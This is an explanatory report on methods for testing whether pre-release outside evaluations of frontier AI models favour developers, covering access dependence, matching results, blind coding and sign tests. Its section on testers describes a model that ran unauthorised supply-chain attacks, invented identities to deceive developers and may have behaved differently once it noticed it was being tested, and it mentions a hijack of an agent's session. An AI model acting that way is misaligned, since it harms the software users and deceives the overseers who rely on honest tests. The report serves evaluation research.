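# Whether pre-release tests of frontier AI models err systematically in the developer's favour

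## The question and the people who test AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing one, a company often lets a few outside organisations examine it to learn, for example, whether it can break into computer networks or does things nobody asked it to do. After the release, anyone with an account can test it. Sometimes the early and late testers report different results for the same model. If the early results repeatedly look better for the developer, one possible reason is that early testers need the developer's permission to do their work, and so judge the model leniently. There are also more ordinary possible reasons, and the main difficulty is telling them all apart.

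### Testers before and after release

A *pre-release tester* is an outside person or organisation that tests a model before the public can use it, with access that the developer grants. A *post-release tester* is one that tests a model after release, through access open to any customer or researcher. The difference is like that between a restaurant critic invited to a preview dinner and one who books a table and pays the bill after the restaurant opens.

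The field of AI model testing is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models and a large free supply of tokens, the units of text by which they bill for use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies funded by taxpayers. They still depend on developers for access, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Smaller specialists include Apollo Research, which looks for models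 that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.

Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A university group or a curious programmer needs an account and enough money to pay for the tokens. Such testers depend on the developer much less, but they are not fully independent, because the developer writes the terms for every account. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues were still asking for them in January 2026.

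The two labels describe an organisation's role in a particular test, so the same organisation can hold both. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. METR tests unreleased models for their developers, and it has also measured Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download (METR, 2025). A tester who needs a special version of a model depends on the developer whether or not the model has been released. In July 2026 AISI ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sold, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

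As far as outsiders can tell, some models have no pre-release tester. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the company's documentation. The rest of this report relies on *pairs*, meaning one pre-release and one post-release result on the same model for the same quantity, and a model with no pre-release test cannot supply one.

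### Why access might bend a finding

The suspicion of bias arises because a developer can refuse outside testers access next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 that companies share their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." NPR found no legal mandate for outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Illinois has enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, but it starts only in 2028. They conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

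People who worry about this often cite the collapse of the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The parallel is imperfect because METR takes no fees and AISI is part of the British state. They could lose access to models, however, which would be serious for an organisation whose whole purpose is to examine them before release. Whether access biases judgment as money does is an open question.

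METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR stands by the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, but it writes there that its need for good working relationships affected some judgment calls. It also writes that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

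*Softening* means reporting a finding more favourably than the tester's own evidence warrants. A restaurant critic softens a review by writing "a kitchen still finding its rhythm" when their notes say "fish cold, sauce split". Leaving out a claim that the evidence does not firmly support is ordinary caution, so what METR admits to is not softening. But a report would favour the developer overall if the tester required solid evidence for unflattering claims and accepted weaker evidence for flattering ones, even if each omission was reasonable on its own.

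In *withholding*, by contrast, the tester leaves a finding unpublished, so it never enters a pair. Contracts that give a developer a say over publication can have the same effect without any decision by the tester. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely lets anyone judge whether negative findings "were softened or withheld".

Deeper access may make the conflict worse. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the access was too narrow, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve team members and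 choose which employees they spoke to. If OpenAI granted all the access its critics wanted, the assessors would have better evidence but also more to lose by annoying the company.

Testers have a reason to be impartial because they depend on their reputations. METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its "highest priority", and donors and governments have no use for a tester whose reports turn out to be wrong. Even the developer gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes. However, concern for reputation restrains testers most where others can detect their errors. A later tester can rerun a benchmark and find that the published score was too low, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a description was too favourable. If testers soften their findings at all, they probably do so more in wording and emphasis than in numbers, and a comparison of scores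 would miss much of it.

Some pre-release testers have published findings unfavourable to the developer. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release and found that the model attacked software it had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

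This result shows that testers who are given access do not always write gentle reports, though they may still go a little easier on developers on average. It is also hard to generalise from AISI. Companies have their own reasons to stay on good terms with a government, so a state institute can probably be blunter than a small nonprofit. AISI also published the result on 28 September 2026, after the release, when the finding could no longer delay the launch.

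### What a single disagreement can show

A *flattering divergence* occurs when the pre-release result in a pair looks better for the developer than the post-release result. The better-looking result is sometimes the lower score. For example, a developer would like its model to score badly at hacking.

If a pre-release tester reported that a model succeeded in 40% of hacking attempts and a post-release tester reported 50%, there would be at least four possible explanations for the gap, only one of which is that the early tester softened the figure.

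Chance alone could produce such a gap. Suppose the model's true success rate is 45% and two testers each make fifty attempts at tasks of equal difficulty. Their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more in about 37% of such pairs, and the later score will be higher in half of those. So even without bias, nearly one pair in five would show a gap at least this large in the developer's favour.

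The model may have changed between the tests. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's safety report, reported that Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anyone who tested Claude Opus 4 after its launch was testing a later version. Developers often use early findings to fix a model, which should make later results look better. But further training can also make a model more capable, and greater hacking ability makes the results look worse.

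Or the testers may have used different methods. AISI tested Astra with its classifiers off, but a customer trying the same attacks through an ordinary account has to get past them. That difference alone would make the pre-release result look worse for OpenAI, so a careless comparison of the two results could hide a softened finding as easily as it could suggest one.

The most important difference in method is *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, retries and computing time. A sprinter will run slower on a single cold attempt in street shoes than with a warm-up, proper shoes and several attempts. AI testers constantly face the same problem. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability that testers measure, according to its summary of that work.

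In a December 2026 test, AISI set several OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI stressed that the test showed the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

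Extra effort by the testers themselves can have a similar effect. While testing ChatGPT Agent, CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with another attack and took control of the agent's session about half the time, OpenAI says. If a pre-release tester had stopped at a similar first judgment and someone else had found the working attack after release, the earlier result would have been more favourable to the developer than the later one, even though nobody had softened it.

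A consistent direction over many pairs is better evidence. Luck pushes as often one way as the other, so it is a poor explanation if forty pairs on forty models nearly all favour the developer. But any cause that pushes steadily in one direction could still explain the pattern. Suppose restaurant critics at preview dinners always write kinder reviews than critics who pay for their meals. The preview critics may want to be invited again, or the food may have been better because the kitchen cooked for thirty guests that evening and now cooks for a hundred and twenty. More reviews would make the gap more certain but would not show what caused it.

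For AI models, two explanations deserve the most attention. The first, softening, is that pre-release testers see unwelcome results but report them too kindly because they want access to the next model. The second, unequal elicitation time, is that they report faithfully what they saw but saw less, because they had days where later testers had months. A hurried tester finds fewer successful attacks and fewer faults, which makes the developer look good.

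One account calls for testers to have more independence, and the other for them to have more time and computing. The two are hard to separate because the problems they describe may share a cause. Chan told Axios that short testing windows and limited access feel "downstream" of the fact that companies share their models voluntarily. A tester with little bargaining power may be reluctant to offend the developer and unable to insist on more time. Developers could therefore benefit from testers' dependence even if every tester were honest.

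## Building pairs and deciding which results flatter the developer

To count the differences that flatter the developer, an investigator lists the models, finds every published pre-release and post-release result for each, matches the results that measured the same thing, and records the size and direction of every difference. Each step involves choices, and an investigator who made them after seeing the scores could reach almost any answer.

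### Finding the results

The investigator should start with a list of models, such as every model that a chosen set of companies released between two dates. Starting from disagreements that made the news would be quicker, but would yield little except disagreements. For each model on the list, the investigator looks for outside tests, though this search will miss unpublished results. Pre-release results appear on testers' websites and in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Post-release results appear in papers, on leaderboards and on blogs.

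Most models will yield no pair. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), only one party had reported a score. The collection includes many obscure models, and frontier models probably attract more testers. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Two testers can therefore be expected to disagree often, even when neither has a motive to shade a result.

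### What has to match

To be comparable, the two test results in a pair must have the same model version, task set, harness, token budget and metric.

The model version is often the hardest to establish. A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved during training, and a pre-release tester may receive an earlier checkpoint than customers do. Longer testing can widen this gap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside tests, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. The investigator should also record whether safeguards were on during each test. Unannounced updates after release and differences between the companies that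 serve a model are further reasons to exclude a pair.

Testers who name the same benchmark may still have used different tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from about 67% to 71%. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI deliberately used smaller sets of tasks, and caution that most of their scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

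The *harness* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task, affects scores far more on some benchmarks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. A single tolerance for all benchmarks, such as "budgets within a factor of two", would therefore discard harmless pairs and might keep misleading ones. The researchers recommend that testers publish scores for a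 range of budgets. If a post-release tester does so, the investigator can use the score at the pre-release tester's budget and keep a pair that would otherwise not match.

Finally, the metric is the rule that turns attempts into a score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two rules for hacking puzzles. AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI has counted a puzzle as solved if the model solves it within 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt would score 20% under AISI's rule and about 93% under OpenAI's.

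Published reports often leave out these details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Asking the testers sometimes helps. When Epoch AI compared hacking scores from several companies, the security firm Irregular confirmed that scores on its benchmark were comparable between developers, but Epoch could not confirm the details of another benchmark with its maker, XBOW.

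### Two false pairs

Two well-documented cases show how large the errors can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for one model, published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

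The same organisation produced both scores, so neither dependence on the developer nor extra months of testing can explain the 37-point gap. The headline runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but this accounts for little of the gap, since the scores at the maximum setting in both harnesses were 62.7% and 98.6%.

If a pre-release tester had used the Provider Adapter and a post-release tester the Standard harness, an investigator who ignored the harness would record a huge divergence in OpenAI's favour. Swapping the harnesses would produce an equally huge divergence against it. Journalists made a similar mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How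 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that preserving reasoning and condensing histories raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games.

The other case involves the model version. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10. AISI used the same network both times, with 10 attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens. Because a low hacking score looks good for a developer, the first result could appear to flatter Anthropic by 30 percentage points.

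Between the two results, however, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The gap on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, either version would lead the other by three or more about 37% of the time. The later result does not count as post-release anyway, because AISI was still using access that Anthropic had granted.

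The two checkpoints also confused some commentators, who concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, they were describing the early checkpoint, while the companies in Anthropic's software-security programme received the stronger one. Outsiders would have had little chance of spotting the false pair if AISI had not stated that its results came from different checkpoints.

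### Which direction looks good

After matching two results, the investigator subtracts one from the other and decides whom the difference favours. A low score makes the developer look good on a *dangerous capability*, such as hacking, while a high score does so on a *marketable capability*, such as mathematics. The investigator must classify behaviour separately. OpenAI, for instance, presents Astra's result in one test as an achievement: it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

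| Kind of measure | Example | Result that looks good | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Share of simulated network attacks completed | Low | −1 |
| Marketable capability | Share of mathematics problems solved | High | +1 |
| Misbehaviour | Share of tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions | Low | −1 |
| Factual error | Share of answers containing invented facts | Low | −1 |
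| Refusal of harmful requests | Share of requests for help with a weapon that the model declines | High | +1 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of ordinary medical questions that the model declines | Low | −1 |
| Strength of safeguards | Share of attempts to get round them that fail | High | +1 |

With these signs, one formula covers every row:

divergence = sign × (pre-release result − post-release result)

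A positive divergence flatters the developer. In the earlier example, scores of 40% and then 50% on a hacking test give a divergence of −1 × (40 − 50) = +10 points. Scores of 60% and then 55% on a mathematics test give +5 points.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests take separate rows because a model can refuse too much. A model that declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill" is annoying and no safer. If a refusal rate combines both kinds of request, a higher rate could make the developer look better or worse, so the investigator should leave it out.

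Hacking results are hard to classify because developers also boast about them. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a web browser's code, alongside 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, an accusation that makes sense only if a high hacking score can benefit a company. Programming results are hard to classify too, since customers pay for that ability and a model that escaped human control would use it.

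The investigator can judge which results flatter the developer by the purpose that the pre-release tester gave for the test. If the tester was looking for danger, a low score flatters the developer. The investigator should then mark every measure on which the developer has advertised a high score, and repeat the count without the pairs that use those measures. This guards against getting the direction wrong, which does more damage than random error because it turns evidence of softening into evidence against it.

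### Comparing written conclusions

A test report contains measured numbers and a written conclusion drawn from them, and these need separate comparisons because two testers can get the same numbers and reach different conclusions. In AISI's first results on Mythos Preview, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, and that AISI could not say whether well-defended systems would hold. Another tester could have concluded from the same result that the model usually fails.

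Conclusions do not come with a scale, so people called coders have to rate them. A coder who suspects pre-release testers of leniency, and knows which report is theirs, may read leniency into it. To prevent this, an assistant who does no rating can copy out the concluding passages, remove the scores, dates, names and any mention of early access, and shuffle the passages from all the pairs together. Two coders then independently rate each passage, perhaps from 0 for "no cause for concern" to 3 for "serious danger". The investigator reunites the pairs and compares the ratings only after the coders have finished.

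When the coders disagree, a third person can decide. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of AI programming agents, a third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, and the work itself, before assigning a final grade. Here that person would also have to work from the disguised passages.

Coders may still be able to tell when a disguised passage was written, for example because it compares the model with a rival that came out after the release. The investigator can check by asking the coders, once they have finished, to guess which passages came from pre-release reports. If they do much better than chance, the ratings were not blind.

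Agreement between coders needs a correction for luck, because two people who rated passages at random would sometimes agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 passages into "reassuring" and "alarming" and agree on 80. If each called half the passages alarming, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If each called only ten passages alarming, chance would produce 82% agreement, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of −0.11.

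*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of programming agents that overstep their permissions, met this problem with rare violations. Kappa between an AI judge and human coders was slightly below zero on two measures, although raw agreement was high. The study attributes this to a known quirk of the kappa formula. In the example above, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement, because the two coders never picked the same passage as alarming. It is sensible to publish both kappa and raw agreement, as *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a study of online discussions, did. Its human coders reached a kappa of only 0.55 on one two-way judgment, and the researchers concluded that the check had failed to confirm their measurements.

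Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable for a scale with several steps, since it can give less weight to a one-step disagreement than to a three-step one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it on a similar task, in which 16 volunteers rated how thoroughly release-time and post-release reports on AI models covered social impacts. Alpha was 0.75 for the release-time reports and 0.83 for the later ones. Of 390 judgments that two people made separately, 85.4% were identical and 96.2% were within one point. Thoroughness is probably easier to agree on than how alarming a paragraph sounds.

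An AI model could do the coding much more cheaply, but its reliability varies. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human coders on a measure about file reading, but only 0.37 on one about instructions. The published reports may also be in the model's training data, in which case removing the names would not blind it.

### Rules to fix in advance

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* built its analysis rules into the software that drew the sample, before any human coding existed. An investigator of pre-release testing can do something similar by publishing the rules with a date. Whoever decides which results match should also work from copies with the scores blacked out.

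The comparison needs a rule for ties. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with only 198 questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be chance. But counting every gap under five points as a tie would largely erase a small, steady lean in the developer's favour, which softening might well produce. Suppose that in 40 pairs the pre-release result looks better by two points on average, and that the differences vary by chance around that average with a standard deviation of four points. About 28 of the 40 pairs would favour the developer, but a five-point threshold would count about 29 of the 40 as ties.

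Checking models one at a time has a similar weakness. Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores and the developers' for any of the leading models it compared, but GPQA has too few questions for such a comparison to detect a two-point difference. The main count should therefore record the direction of every difference and treat only equal scores as ties, after rounding both to the precision of the less precise score. The rounding matters when someone has read a score off a chart, as Epoch did with several of AISI's. A second count can apply a threshold if the investigator chose it beforehand.

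Another rule has to say what happens when one model has several results. ARC Prize published twelve for Astra on a single benchmark, from 17.5% to 99.9%. People who compile scores choose between them in different ways:

- *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, takes the developer's own figure where there is one and otherwise follows a written order of preference among other reports and leaderboards.
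- Epoch AI takes the most recent figure when OpenAI's system cards give more than one.
- OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives the highest score at any reasoning setting, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

None of these is suitable for pairing results. The developer's own figure is not an outside result, the most recent figure widens the gap in time between the two tests, and choosing the highest figure favours whoever ran the most variations. It is better to pair the two results with the closest settings, and to average if several are equally close. If a post-release tester ran Astra on the Standard harness at the "high" reasoning setting, that result should be paired with ARC Prize's 54.8%, and the other eleven results are irrelevant. One model may still supply pairs on several benchmarks, but those pairs are not independent of each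 other, so each needs a label naming its model.

Partial matches need a rule too. A pair should always be excluded if the model versions are known to differ. If one other item differs or is missing, the pair can go into a second, looser count, with a note of which way the mismatch would push the result. For example, a larger token budget after release tends to raise hacking scores, which creates a flattering divergence by itself. *Rufus-Air* is stricter and drops any score that does not name its benchmark version, even the developer's own. A rule that strict may leave very few pairs, because published reports omit so many settings. If only the looser count favours developers, the mismatches should be the first explanation to check.

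Post-release testers cannot match some of the settings that developers use. Forlini reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5% on Astra's launch page, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

On the same page, Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. These were OpenAI's own figures, but outside testers correct theirs too. The rules should therefore require the investigator to use each figure as it stood on a date chosen in advance, save a copy, and log every revision.

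## The sign test and other tests for paired results

Once an investigator has matched the results and calculated the differences, some will be positive and some negative. A statistical test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if both directions were equally likely. The simplest, the sign test, ignores the size of the differences and counts only how many are positive and how many are negative.

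### Counting the flattering pairs

John Arbuthnot used the reasoning behind the sign test in 1710. He examined 82 years of London birth records and found that boys outnumbered girls in every year. If a majority of boys and a majority of girls had been equally likely each year, the probability of this result would have been 1 in 2⁸², so he concluded that the chances were unequal.

For AI tests, the investigator first drops the ties. If nothing pushes the results in either direction, each remaining pair is like a toss of a fair coin, equally likely to favour the developer or go against it. Five pairs can then fall in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. All five favour the developer in only one of these, so the probability of that result is 1/32, or about 0.03. Exactly four do in five others, so the probability of at least four is 6/32, or about 0.19.

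The general formula is

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this *p-value* is below 0.05. Four pairs can never reach that level, because even four out of four gives 1/16.

The p-value of 1/32 is the probability that a fair coin gives five heads in five tosses, not the probability that the testers are unbiased. Someone with good reasons to trust the testers could still trust them after five such pairs. A fair coin may also be the wrong benchmark, because later testers usually have more time.

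These p-values are *one-sided*, since they count only outcomes that lean towards the developer. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided outcomes in the other direction, which doubles the p-value, so five out of five would give 0.0625 and miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-sided test suits the suspicion that early testers soften their findings, because that suspicion predicts a direction. But an investigator must choose it before seeing the data, and can't then use it to conclude that early testers are unusually harsh.

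### A worked example with eight models

Epoch AI has published a small data set that is useful for illustrating the method. For each of eight companies, Epoch took the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025, and compared its own score for that model on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with the developer's. The developers' figures are mostly self-reported, and none came from a tester who depended on a developer for access, so the comparison is not evidence about pre-release testers.

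| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 7 |

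Six of the eight differences are positive, and so favour the developer, and the average difference is about 0.7 points. The sign test compares this split with eight tosses of a fair coin. Of the 256 possible sequences of tosses, 28 have exactly six heads, 8 have seven and 1 has eight. The chance of six or more heads, which is the one-sided p-value, is therefore 37/256, or about 0.14.

Epoch instead tested each model separately, dividing the difference by the standard error of Epoch's score (a measure of how far that score might be off by chance). For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55, far below the 1.96 that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires. The most extreme values, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, are 1 and −1, with p-values of 0.32. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

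That method can catch one company with a badly inflated score, but it easily misses a small bias that many companies share. Epoch's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a single model's score would have to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to be significant. If every developer's figure were exactly two points higher than Epoch's, none of the eight separate tests would show a significant difference, but the sign test would give a p-value of 1/256.

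Separate tests of this kind also waste some information. A standard error of two or three points on a 198-question test probably comes mostly from the choice of questions, since a different 198 might have been easier or harder. But both scores in a pair come from the same questions, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question and calls the gain in precision "free". Outsiders can rarely do this, because testers seldom release question-by-question results.

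Even question-by-question data would not make a test of this length very sensitive. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a real difference between two models must be at least 13.2 points to be detected four times out of five if each model answers every question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Two testers of the same model should be able to detect smaller differences, because the model will mostly have difficulty with the same questions in both tests.

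One of the eight pairs, Mistral's, arguably should be excluded. Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a figure from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. Without this pair, six of seven differences favour the developer, the average difference rises to 1.1 points and the p-value falls to 8/128, or about 0.06.

There is a good reason to leave Mistral out of a study of self-reported scores, but it is also the pair that goes most strongly against the suspected bias in the developer's favour. Anyone who excluded it after seeing the table would find it hard to prove that the result had not influenced the decision. The rules for including pairs therefore need to be written and dated before anyone sees the results.

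*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package for analysing AI tests that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so it would report none for these eight pairs. It also puts estimates with ranges of uncertainty ahead of p-values, which is sensible here. Six of the eight pairs are flattering, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 93% for the true share (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). The interval for the average difference is about −0.7 to +2.0 points, assuming roughly bell-shaped variation. There are too few data to tell whether results are biased in the developers' favour, but any such bias on this benchmark is probably no more than a couple of points.

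### Using the size of the differences

The sign test counts DeepSeek's difference of 0.2 points and Mistral's difference of 2.7 points equally. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight. The investigator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that go against the developer. In Epoch's data these are ranks 1 and 7, for a total of 8.

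If neither direction were more likely, each rank would be equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. There are 256 ways to assign signs to the eight ranks, and in 25 of them the ranks with minus signs add up to 8 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 25/256, or about 0.10. This is a little lower than the sign test's p-value because one of the two unfavourable differences is the smallest of the eight.

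Ranks still discard some information, since a gap of 30 points and a gap of 3 might hold neighbouring ranks. The *sign-flip permutation test* uses the differences themselves. Suppose three pairs have divergences of +4, +3 and −1, with an average of 2. If neither direction were more likely, each number could just as well have had the opposite sign, so there are eight possible data sets of the same sizes. Only two of them have an average of 2 or more: the one the investigator saw, and the one with +4, +3 and +1. The p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. In general,

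p = (number of sign patterns whose average is at least the observed average) / 2ⁿ

For Epoch's eight pairs this happens to equal the sign test's 37/256, because Mistral's large negative difference lowers the average.

Forty pairs have about a trillion sign patterns, so a computer usually tries a random sample of them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI programming help, went through every pattern for comparisons of up to 20 tasks and drew 100,000 at random for a comparison of 36. With random draws the formula becomes

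p = (1 + number of drawn patterns whose average is at least the observed average) / (1 + number of draws)

The extra 1 represents the observed pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without it the p-value could be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. Sign-flip tests are now common in AI research. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a one-sided version at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

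Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests usually need fewer pairs than the sign test, but they make the stronger assumption that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no lean, so that a gap of +10 is as likely as a gap of −10. *Randomization Inference* (2024) shows that they remain approximately valid when the symmetry is only approximate, but this does not cover a badly lopsided distribution. Suppose nine of ten pairs each go against the developer by one point, and the tenth favours the developer by 20 points because the pre-release tester missed something serious. The average then favours the developer by 1.1 points. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.999, while the sign-flip test gives exactly 0.5 because the average depends almost entirely on the sign of the one large difference.

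If "err systematically in the developer's favour" means that those ten testers usually err that way, the sign test is the right one. If a single large miss matters more than nine small ones, as it might for a test of bioweapons knowledge, the investigator should look at the average error and describe the large miss separately.

The sizes of differences are also hard to compare across benchmarks. A five-point difference may be ordinary variation on a set of ten simulated attacks but remarkable on a test with thousands of questions. If the testers have published enough to calculate standard errors, dividing each difference by its standard error before ranking the differences or flipping their signs removes most of this problem. Without this step, the noisiest benchmarks dominate the result.

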